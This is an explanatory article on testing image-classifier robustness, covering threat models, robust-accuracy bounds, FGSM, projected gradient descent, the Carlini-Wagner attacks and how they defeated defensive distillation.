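# Using released Carlini-Wagner attack code to test and compare claims of neural network robustness

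## What a robustness claim says, and why it depends on the attack

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as the name of an object or a digit. Neural networks do this very well on ordinary pictures, but in 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues noticed that a small, carefully chosen change that a person could hardly see could make a network return a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have since proposed many defences, which are ways of training or modifying a network to resist such changes. They usually test a defence by attacking it and counting how often the attack fails. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, released the code of three strong attacks for this purpose and suggested that designers at least try them before trusting a new defence.

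### One image and three distances

A handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the network receives a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The network computes ten scores from these numbers, called logits, one for each digit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten.

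Suppose the logit is 4 for "7", 2 for "1" and 0 for the other eight digits. Softmax then gives "7" a probability of 0.78 and "1" a probability of 0.11, so the label is 7. Someone then alters the pixels slightly, so that the logit for "7" drops to 2.9 and the logit for "1" rises to 3.1. The picture still looks like a 7, but the label is now 1. The perturbation is the list of 784 pixel differences between the old image and the new one.

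There are three common ways to measure the size of a perturbation. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that changed, the L2 distance is the perturbation's Euclidean length, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any pixel value. They can give very different values for the same perturbation. Turning one black pixel fully white gives 1 on all three, but changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 (0.1 times the square root of 784) and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which distance is best, and they note that none matches human perception perfectly.

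An attacker with no limits could redraw the 7 as a 1, and the network would be right to change its answer. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack). The attacker's changes to the image are usually limited by a maximum on one of the three distances, called the perturbation budget and written ε. The attacker is usually assumed to have white-box access, which means having the network's parameters and being able to compute its gradients, which give the direction in which to move each pixel to raise or lower a score. A model that withstands white-box attackers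 also withstands those who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

### Proof from below, attack from above

For the 7 there is some smallest perturbation that changes the label. Call its size d. Finding d exactly would mean ruling out every closer image, which is usually intractable. What people can do is bound it. A proof that no image within distance r gets a wrong label establishes that d is at least r. An attack that produces a wrongly labelled image at distance s establishes that d is at most s. The same ordering holds for a whole test set at a given budget:

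share of images proven safe ≤ share truly safe ≤ share that survives an attack

The share on the right, which counts only images that the model still classifies correctly, is what papers report as robust accuracy.

Anyone can check a successful attack by measuring the distance and running the image through the network, without trusting the code that found it. A failed attack shows only that this code, with these settings, found no adversarial example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender must show that none exists. A measurement made with an attack can only overestimate robustness, because every adversarial example the attack misses is counted as a success for the model. Testing more images does not remove this bias. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018),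 in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary test error, which is an unbiased estimate.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how close a good attack comes to the smallest perturbation that works. They used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for exact verification. They ran a Carlini-Wagner attack on ten images towards each of the nine wrong labels, then had a verification program search for the closest adversarial example that exists. Under L-infinity distance, the program finished on 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, an average improvement of about 12%. This is good evidence for trusting a strong attack's average on a plain network. It is weaker evidence about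 any single image, because in many cases gradient descent had settled in a local minimum and the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack found. The result also doesn't show how well the attack works against a defence that disrupts its search.

Occasionally the two bounds meet. For one MNIST classifier at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives an adversarial example for 4.38% of the samples and proves that the classifier is robust on all the others. The classifier's robust accuracy on those images is therefore 95.62%, and no better attack can lower it.

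On harder datasets, proven accuracy is still far below accuracy measured under attack. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and its usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight steps of an 8-bit pixel value. The most robust model in *VanillaBench* (2026) has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. At the same budget, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports a proven accuracy of 35.84% for its new method. These are different models, so the two figures are not upper and lower bounds on the same model's robust accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports proven accuracy above 35.84% at this budget for methods that limit how fast a network's output can change. But the evidence for the highest scores comes from attacks. Proofs are also limited, because they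 usually cover only the images that someone checked.

### Two kinds of attack, two kinds of number

Attack designers set up the search in one of two ways, where D is the chosen distance, f the model, L its loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) and y the correct label:

- Fixed-budget attack: find x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε that makes L(f(x′), y) as large as possible.
- Minimum-norm attack: find x′ with f(x′) ≠ y that makes D(x, x′) as small as possible.

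A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image, which gives an attack success rate at that budget. Robust accuracy is 1 minus that rate if images the model already misclassified count as successes. Some papers compute the rate only over images the model originally classified correctly. Then a model with 90% accuracy on clean images and a 50% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 45%, not 50%.

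A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and authors usually report the mean or the median. Suppose the distances for five images of a 7 are 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40. The median, 0.20, is roughly the budget at which half the attacks succeed. The same list gives robust accuracy at any budget, such as 80% at 0.1 and 40% at 0.3. A single fixed-budget run at 0.3 would give only the 40%. The Carlini-Wagner attacks are minimum-norm attacks, so comparing their results with a robust accuracy at 8/255 requires the individual distances, not just the mean.

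Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, run more than a hundred attack implementations and keep the smallest distance any of them found for each image. They call the result an empirical lower bound, which can mislead because the model's true minimum may be lower.

### The fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

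x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss used in training and θ stands for the network's parameters. Every pixel moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The rationale is that networks behave almost linearly, and in a linear model many small changes add up. If the gap between the logits for "7" and "1" were a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with weights of average size 0.05, then moving every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction would shift the gap by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or about 3.9, which is more than the gap of 2 in the example above. On one MNIST network, with ε at 0.25, the method produced errors on 89.4% of images. Its inventors designed it for speed, and it is a poor test of a defence. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.7 after testing with this method alone. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards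 Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can tell them apart.

Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times at a smaller size α. After each step it projects the image back into the allowed region, which for L-infinity means clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. It usually starts from a random point inside the region, and a careful tester restarts it several times and keeps any successful result. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, more than enough to move from the original image to the edge of the region. They also ran the attack from 100,000 starting points on each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients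 would do much better. The conjecture rests on experiments with particular networks, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the attack as the standard benchmark.

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current network at each step and then adjusts its parameters so that it classifies the resulting images correctly. The goal is to find the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of the largest loss any allowed perturbation can cause. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with the fast gradient sign method, and the error on that method's own examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way at large budgets had no robustness to projected gradient descent, because they had overfitted to a narrow set of examples. Training against projected gradient descent worked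 much better. In the verification study, Carlini and colleagues proved the benefit on a small scale. Across 35 cases, such training raised the average true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, although the minimum shrank in seven of them. Robust models also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* trail the best ordinary model by 5.85 percentage points on average.

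### What "90% robust accuracy" leaves unsaid

Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained MNIST network in many ways, some without access to its parameters. The rows below show its accuracy on clean images and under five of their white-box attacks, each with an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
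| Projected gradient descent | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Every row uses the same network and threat model. An author who stopped at the fifth row could truthfully report "over 90% robust accuracy" based on those results, but the sixth row shows that the claim is false. A robust accuracy figure therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, threat model, attack and attack settings. The original results also include a line labelled "CW", at 94.0%. For that line, Mądry and colleagues optimised Carlini and Wagner's loss function with 40 steps of projected gradient descent instead of running the released minimum-norm attack. A reader who sees "CW" in a results table should check which of the two it means.

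A robustness score also depends on the attack's code. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, warn that a good score may come from a robust model or merely from a weak implementation of the attack. They ask authors to report the library's version number along with the attack and its parameters, and they change the major version number whenever a bug fix alters a benchmark result. Cinà and colleagues confirm that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results.

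A weak attack may rank models in the wrong order because it overstates the robustness of some more than others. The main reason is gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a network might first round each pixel to the nearest of the 256 values an ordinary image file can store. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method returns the 7 unchanged. But rounding does not alter perturbations made of whole steps of 1/255, so the old adversarial examples built from such steps still work.

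Suppose that models A and B both classify the same 100 clean images correctly. Within the budget, adversarial examples exist for 40 of the images on A and for 70 on B, so the true robust accuracies are 60% and 30%. A weak attack finds 35 of the 40 on A but only 20 of the 70 on B, which masks its gradients. The published figures would then be 65% for A and 80% for B, making the worse model look better by 15 points. A stronger attack that finds 39 on A and 66 on B gives 61% and 34%, which restores the right order. The order is reversed whenever the number of extra examples the attack misses on the worse model (here 50 minus 5) is greater than the better model's true lead (here 30).

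Uesato and colleagues found a reversal of this kind on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Under the original evaluations, PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up each image before classifying it, scored 75%, and adversarial training scored 47%. Stronger attacks reduced PixelDefend's score to below 10%, while the upper bound for adversarial training stayed at 47%. Athalye and colleagues used different attack methods at nearly the same budget and reported 9% for PixelDefend and 47% for adversarial training.

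## How the Carlini and Wagner attacks find a small change

All three Carlini and Wagner attacks turn the search for the closest wrongly labelled image into a minimisation problem that gradient descent can handle. The L2 attack does this most directly. Gradient descent works badly on the L0 and L-infinity distances, so the attacks for those distances solve a series of easier problems instead.

### Replacing the condition with a penalty

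Call the original image x, the perturbation δ and the label the attacker wants t. C(x + δ) is the label that the network gives the altered image, and D is the chosen distance. The attacker's problem is to

minimise D(x, x + δ)

such that C(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ is between 0 and 1

This is a targeted attack. A tester who will accept any wrong label can run it once for each wrong label and keep the closest result.

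Gradient descent can't use the condition on the label. The label stays the same until it suddenly flips, so it gives no hint about which way to move. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for a function f that is zero or less exactly when the label is t, and that falls gradually as the image approaches that point. They then drop the condition on the label and add f to the distance:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

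The positive number c is the trade-off constant. This is called a penalty method in optimisation, because breaking the condition is now possible but adds a penalty. Szegedy and colleagues had already attacked networks this way. Their f was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to a label.

The L2 attack uses a difference of logits instead. If Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i for the altered image x′, then

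f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner part takes the highest logit among the other classes and subtracts the target's logit. For the handwritten 7 above, with a logit of 4 for "7" and 2 for "1", an attack towards "1" starts with f at 2. The difference is 0 when the logit for "1" equals the highest other logit, and negative when it is larger.

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed every other logit. The outer max stops f from falling below −κ, so once the target leads by κ, only the distance term can still be reduced. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their attacks, which requires no margin. A larger κ gives images that are farther from the original but that the network misclassifies with higher confidence, so *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats κ as a minimum robustness for the adversarial example. With κ =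 5, the softmax gives the target at least e⁵, or about 148, times the probability of any other class. In an untargeted attack, f is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and it also cannot fall below −κ.

### A linear example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, both mid-grey, and the correct class leads the target by 2. Suppose also that the network is linear around this image and that the gradient of the lead is (3, 4). Raising the first pixel by 0.1 then raises the lead by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.4.

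Moving directly against the gradient shrinks the lead fastest. The gradient's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so moving a distance s in that direction leaves a lead of 2 − 5s. The lead reaches zero at s = 0.4, so the shortest perturbation that removes it changes the two pixels by −0.24 and −0.32.

With κ at 0, the L2 attack minimises the squared distance plus c times whatever lead remains:

s² + c · max(2 − 5s, 0)

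While the lead is positive, the slope of this sum is 2s − 5c, which is zero at s = 2.5c. At c = 0.1 the minimum is at s = 0.25, where the correct class still leads by 0.75. The attack fails, even though an adversarial example exists at 0.4, because at this c the last part of the journey costs more in distance than it saves in f. At c = 0.16 the minimum reaches 0.4 and the attack succeeds. (Strictly, the two classes tie there. The released L0 code adds 0.01 to the difference to get past the tie.)

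Raising c further does not move the minimum, because beyond 0.4 the penalty is zero and only s² remains, which grows with s. Raising κ moves the minimum farther out because the target has to lead by κ. With κ = 1, this requires a distance of 0.6 and a c of at least 0.24.

In this linear setting the smallest c that works is 2d/g, where d is the distance to the point where the label changes and g is the length of the gradient. Both vary between images, so the right c does too. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the attack on MNIST and found best values of c from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ (about 0.0005 to 32). Adversarially trained models often needed higher values. This follows from the formula if such training increases d or decreases g.

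The scale of the logits also matters. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no label and no distance, but it makes g 100 times larger, so c has to be 100 times smaller. A search over c can compensate for a moderate change of scale. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, warn that extreme scaling may still mask the gradients, and they divide the difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits to remove the effect.

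### Searching for the smallest c that works

A very large c can make the search end too far from the original image. Once c is large enough for the attack to succeed, raising it further doesn't move the minimum, but gradient descent doesn't always find the exact minimum. It moves in steps, and the squared distance has no slope at the original image, so the first steps follow the direction in which f falls fastest. With a large c, the distance term stays negligible for a long time. In a curved network, the direction in which f first falls fastest is often not the direction of the nearest adversarial example.

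Carlini and Wagner tested how c affects the attack on MNIST, using values from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew. Carlini and Wagner chose the smallest c that produces an adversarial example. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance obtained with the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

The L2 attack finds this value with a modified binary search. In the linear example, a search between 0.1, which fails, and 1, which works, would try 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, which all succeed, and then 0.156, which fails. The answer lies between 0.156 and 0.2125, and each further try halves the gap. Every try is a complete run of gradient descent, which makes the attack slow. Papernot and colleagues mention that users can save time by fixing c, but in this example a tester who fixed c at 0.1 would wrongly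 record the image as robust.

Later attacks, such as the one Rony, Hafemann and colleagues propose, avoid this search and need far fewer steps.

Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner start from several random points near the original image, no farther away than the closest adversarial example found so far. According to an early version of their paper, these extra starts shortened the perturbations by 12% on average.

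### Keeping the pixels valid

Minimizing the sum of distance and penalty pushes the image toward the label the attacker wants, but every pixel must also lie between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to enforce this limit.

Here, projected gradient descent clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1 after every step. This works well with simple gradient descent, but it can work poorly with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because clipping changes the image in a way the momentum doesn't account for.

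Clipped gradient descent leaves the variables unbounded and clips only the copy that goes into f. If a variable has risen to 1.3, the network receives 1, and a small change to the variable makes no difference. The gradient is then zero, so the search may never lower the variable, even if a lower value would help.

The third way, which Carlini and Wagner adopted, is a change of variables. The search runs over a new list of numbers w, and the image is computed from them:

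x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the pixel always falls between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives mid-grey and a w of 1 gives 0.88. The full L2 attack is therefore to find the w that minimises

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

Any optimiser can be used because no limits remain to be enforced. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable. All three reached equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. In 92% of runs, it came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 steps.

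Under the tanh conversion, a fully black or white pixel corresponds to an infinite w, so the code has to shrink the pixel range very slightly before converting an image. In *l0_attack.py*, the released L0 code (Carlini, 2016), a black pixel starts where tanh is almost flat. A small change in w moves it about a million times less than it would move a mid-grey pixel. Most of an MNIST image is black, so this affects most of its pixels. Adam partly offsets the difference because it scales each variable's step according to the size of that variable's recent gradients.

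Carlini and Wagner treat pixel values as continuous during the search, then round them at the end because an image file allows only 256 values. Their perturbations are small enough for rounding to matter, particularly when κ is 0, because the result then lies only just past the point where the label changes.

In the linear example, let both pixels start at 128. The ideal changes of −0.24 and −0.32 are decreases of 61.2 and 81.6 steps of 1/255. Rounding to 61 and 82 steps leaves the target ahead by 0.004, so the attack still works. At 61 and 81 steps, the correct class would lead by 0.012 and the attack would fail. When rounding makes an attack fail, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, and they report that the search never failed. Their success rates count only images that still work after rounding.

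### Seven objectives compared

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit difference by experiment. They tried seven versions of f with each of the three ways of handling pixel limits on 1,000 random instances. For each instance, they ran 20 steps of binary search over c, with 10,000 iterations of Adam at each step. The table gives the mean L2 distance on MNIST for randomly chosen targets, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

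| Objective f | Tanh | Clipped | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| Difference of probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Difference of probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
| Difference of logits | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
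| Difference of logits, smoothed | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

The means cover only successful attacks. The 3.22 in the second row is therefore not a good result, because it leaves out the 56% of instances on which the attack failed. The distances are about twice the 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner report elsewhere for the L2 attack on MNIST, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.

Carlini and Wagner write that the best and worst objectives differ by a factor of three and that cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, is the worst. The table supports a weaker claim, since cross-entropy always succeeded and its perturbations were about 25% longer than those of the logit difference under tanh. Ratios above three appear only in the projected column, for the two differences of probabilities. The table still strongly supports using logits, because no objective in it combines full success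 with clearly shorter distances than the logit difference. The evidence for tanh is weaker because, although tanh clearly beats clipping, projected descent did slightly better for the best objectives.

Readers can't reproduce the logarithm row from the paper alone, because its printed formula takes the logarithm of a number that can never be positive.

In *nn robust attacks*, the guide to the released code, Carlini (2016) asks for a model without the softmax. If a tester used a model that returns probabilities, the attack would use the difference of probabilities instead of the logit difference, and that version failed on more than half the instances under tanh.

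#### Why no single c suits cross-entropy

Carlini and Wagner explain that f and the distance should stay in rough balance throughout the search, and that cross-entropy prevents this. In a network with two classes where the correct one leads by ℓ, an untargeted attack tries to raise the cross-entropy of the correct label, which is log(1 + e^(−ℓ)). The slope of this function with respect to the lead has size 1/(1 + e^ℓ), which is 0.0000008 at a lead of 14 and 0.5 at a lead of 0. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000001, around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

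Now suppose that the lead starts at 14 and that its gradient again has length 5, in an image with enough pixels to make the distance of 2.8 possible. With the logit difference, the attack succeeds once c reaches 1.12. With cross-entropy, gradient descent stalls within about 0.2 of the original image for every c below roughly 35,000. At 35,000 the image moves farther, but the slope of the loss then grows quickly. By the time the label changes, the loss pushes the image outwards about 16,000 times as hard as the distance term pulls it back. The image keeps moving until its pixels hit their limits, so a c large enough to get the search past the stall is far too large to find a small change.

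This argument applies to raising the loss on the correct label. A targeted attack can instead lower the cross-entropy of the target label, which gives a large gradient from the start. But this loss keeps falling as the target becomes more probable, even after the label has changed. In the first linear example, the attack would stop at the ideal distance of 0.4 only if c were exactly 0.32, and at c = 1 it would reach 0.62. With the logit difference, the attack stops at 0.4 for any c from 0.16 up. A fine enough search over c can still get a good result from the target's cross-entropy, which may be why that row of the table is only moderately worse.

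### The L0 attack: freezing pixels one by one

Changing a pixel by 0.09 or 0.11 instead of 0.10 leaves the L0 distance the same, so the gradient of the distance is zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent therefore can't use this gradient to identify which pixels could be left unchanged.

Carlini and Wagner use the L2 attack to find out. At first it may change every pixel. Each round then has three steps:

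1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still allowed to change.
2. Estimate how much each pixel contributed, by multiplying its change δᵢ by the gradient of f at that pixel.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value.

The rounds continue until the L2 attack fails, and the last successful image is the result. To save time, each round starts from the previous solution instead of the original image. If a run fails within a round, the attack doubles c and tries again. The round fails only when c passes a very high limit.

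In the linear example, the L2 attack changes the pixels by −0.24 and −0.32. The first change closes 3 × 0.24 = 0.72 of the lead and the second closes 4 × 0.32 = 1.28, so the L0 attack freezes the first pixel. The second pixel must then close the whole lead alone, which it does with a change of −0.5. Freezing it too would leave nothing to change, so the attack stops at one changed pixel, with an L2 distance of 0.5 instead of 0.4.

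Carlini and Wagner found that ranking pixels only by the size of their change, though simpler, left 1.5 times as many changed pixels. Their own method is greedy and never unfreezes a pixel, so it can miss a smaller set of pixels that would also work.

The released code differs from the paper's description in ways that matter to anyone reimplementing the attack. In the paper, the attack freezes the pixel with the smallest product of gradient and change. If the product keeps its sign, that is the most useful pixel, because a change that lowers f has the opposite sign to the gradient and so makes the product negative. Carlini's code ranks pixels using absolute values, which gives the intended order. The code also takes the gradient of the whole objective, including the distance term, and may freeze several pixels in a round, such as up to three when 100 pixels are still changed.

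### The L-infinity attack: a shrinking threshold

The L-infinity distance has a useful gradient, but only for one pixel at a time. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The distance is 0.50, so minimising it reduces the change to the first pixel but not the second, while minimising f may still increase the change to the second. After the next step, the two values may have swapped. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent soon got stuck alternating between two such positions.

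Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The penalty now applies to both pixels in the example whenever τ is below 0.49. (The printed formula leaves out the absolute value, without which a pixel could become darker without a penalty.) The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution in which all changes are below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from that solution. It stops when it can no longer keep every change below τ. It searches for c by doubling, as in the L0 attack.

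For the linear example, the best L-infinity solution lowers both pixels by 2/7, or about 0.286, because 3 × 0.286 + 4 × 0.286 = 2. After eleven reductions, τ is 0.314, and a solution still exists below it. The next reduction lowers τ to 0.282, where no solution exists, so the attack ends with a distance between 0.286 and 0.314. Even when each run of gradient descent works perfectly, the result can be up to about 10% above the true minimum.

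### The distances reported in 2016

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with the best existing attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear and moves the image to where that approximation predicts a new label. The saliency-map attack repeatedly picks a pair of pixels to change that will make the target class more likely and the other classes less likely. Iterative gradient sign repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. For both gradient-sign methods, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest allowed change that worked.

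The table shows mean distances, again with success rates below 100% in brackets. The L0 and L-infinity rows use random targets. DeepFool can't target a particular label, so the L2 rows use the easiest wrong label for each image.

| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini-Wagner | 16 | 13 |
| L0 | Saliency map, using logits | 56 | 58 |
| L0 | Saliency map, using probabilities | 45 | 110 |
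| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 |
| L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) |
| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 |

The advantage was large for L0 and L2, but for L-infinity it was large only against the single-step method. Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples for every distance and dataset, but with the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign had a smaller average distance (0.0078) than their L-infinity attack (0.0092). The easiest-target figures for CIFAR-10 look too small, because the network was only 80% accurate and an image it already misclassifies needs no change.

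Carlini and Wagner also attacked Inception v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. When any wrong class counted as success, the L2 attack's changes had an average L2 distance of 0.32, against 0.91 for DeepFool. With random target classes, the L0 attack changed an average of 410 pixels, under half a percent of the image. Carlini and Wagner did not run the saliency-map attack on ImageNet, because checking all pairs of pixels would have taken about 2³⁶ operations per step. They therefore list it as failing on every image.

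Carlini and Wagner wrote their own versions of the competing attacks, except for the saliency-map attack, for which they adapted existing library code. The comparison therefore depends partly on how well they implemented each attack, and a better version of DeepFool or iterative gradient sign might have narrowed the gap.

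## Defensive distillation, and how the code became a baseline

Carlini and Wagner ran the comparisons above on ordinary networks, but they developed the attacks to test defensive distillation, which was one of the few defences that seemed to work well at the time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that it cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from about 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

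### Training one network on another's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one. The small network learns from the probabilities the large one gives to every class, instead of from the correct labels alone. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1", from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size. They hoped the extra information would stop the second network from fitting the training images too tightly.

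The method depends on a number T, called the temperature. The softmax divides every logit z by T before computing the probabilities:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. The handwritten 7 from the earlier sections has a logit of 4 for "7", 2 for "1" and 0 for the other digits. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "7" is 0.78. At a temperature of 100, it is 0.103, barely above the 0.101 for "1".

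Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the correct labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

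Papernot and colleagues tested the distilled networks with the saliency-map attack. They took 100 images from each dataset and tried to turn each one into all nine wrong labels, stopping an attempt after changing 112 pixel values. With distillation at a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% (about four of the 900 attempts) on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

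Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients that an attacker would use. The mean gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 test images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and for 7,908 on the distilled network. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother, so that an attacker would have to change an image more to change its label.

They argued mathematically that a higher temperature shrinks the gradient of every probability if the logits stay the same. Step 4 lowers the temperature again, but they expected the network's weights to preserve the lower sensitivity. They wrote that this intuition needed further analysis and acknowledged that other attacks might still work.

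### Large logits and vanishing gradients

Training changes the logits, which the argument treats as fixed. A network that divides its logits by 100 can produce the same probabilities as an ordinary network if its logits are 100 times larger, and minimising cross-entropy pushes them towards that size. Carlini and Wagner found that the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the network distilled at a temperature of 100.

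For the handwritten 7, the distilled network might have logits of 400, 200 and eight zeros. At a temperature of 100, these give "7" a probability of 0.78. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "1" is e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer records a zero. The gradients of the probabilities also round to zero, so an attack that follows them has no direction to move in. But multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change any label, so if that were the only difference between the two networks, they would have the same adversarial examples.

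Papernot and colleagues measured tiny gradients, which fits this explanation. They used 32-bit arithmetic, which starts to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so a mean gradient under 10⁻⁴⁰ more likely reflects rounding than a smooth network.

The earlier attacks failed for different reasons. Szegedy and colleagues' attack and DeepFool failed because the gradients were zero. So did the form of the saliency-map attack that Papernot and colleagues used against distillation, because it worked with probabilities. An older form of that attack used logits but treated all changes to them as equally important, a flaw that larger logits made much worse. For example, if changing a pixel raised the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack did not change the pixel, even though the least likely class still had a probability of practically zero.

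Simple changes made some of these attacks work again. Carlini and Wagner fixed Szegedy and colleagues' attack by replacing its loss with the logit difference, and they note that dividing the logits by T would also restore its gradients. They report that the same division did not help the fast gradient sign method, for reasons they could not explain.

*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a targeted version of the gradient sign method does get past distillation, and attributes this to the targeting rather than to any sophistication in the attack. This fits the earlier description of cross-entropy, whose gradient is large from the start for a target label but almost zero for a correct label that the network is certain of. But a program loses this large gradient if it rounds the target's probability to zero before taking the logarithm,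 which may be why targeted attacks failed at first in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

### How much farther the attacks had to go

Carlini and Wagner trained their own distilled networks at a temperature of 100, and all three of their attacks succeeded on 100% of images. The attacks use logits, so the saturated softmax doesn't affect them, and the search over c compensates for the logits' larger scale.

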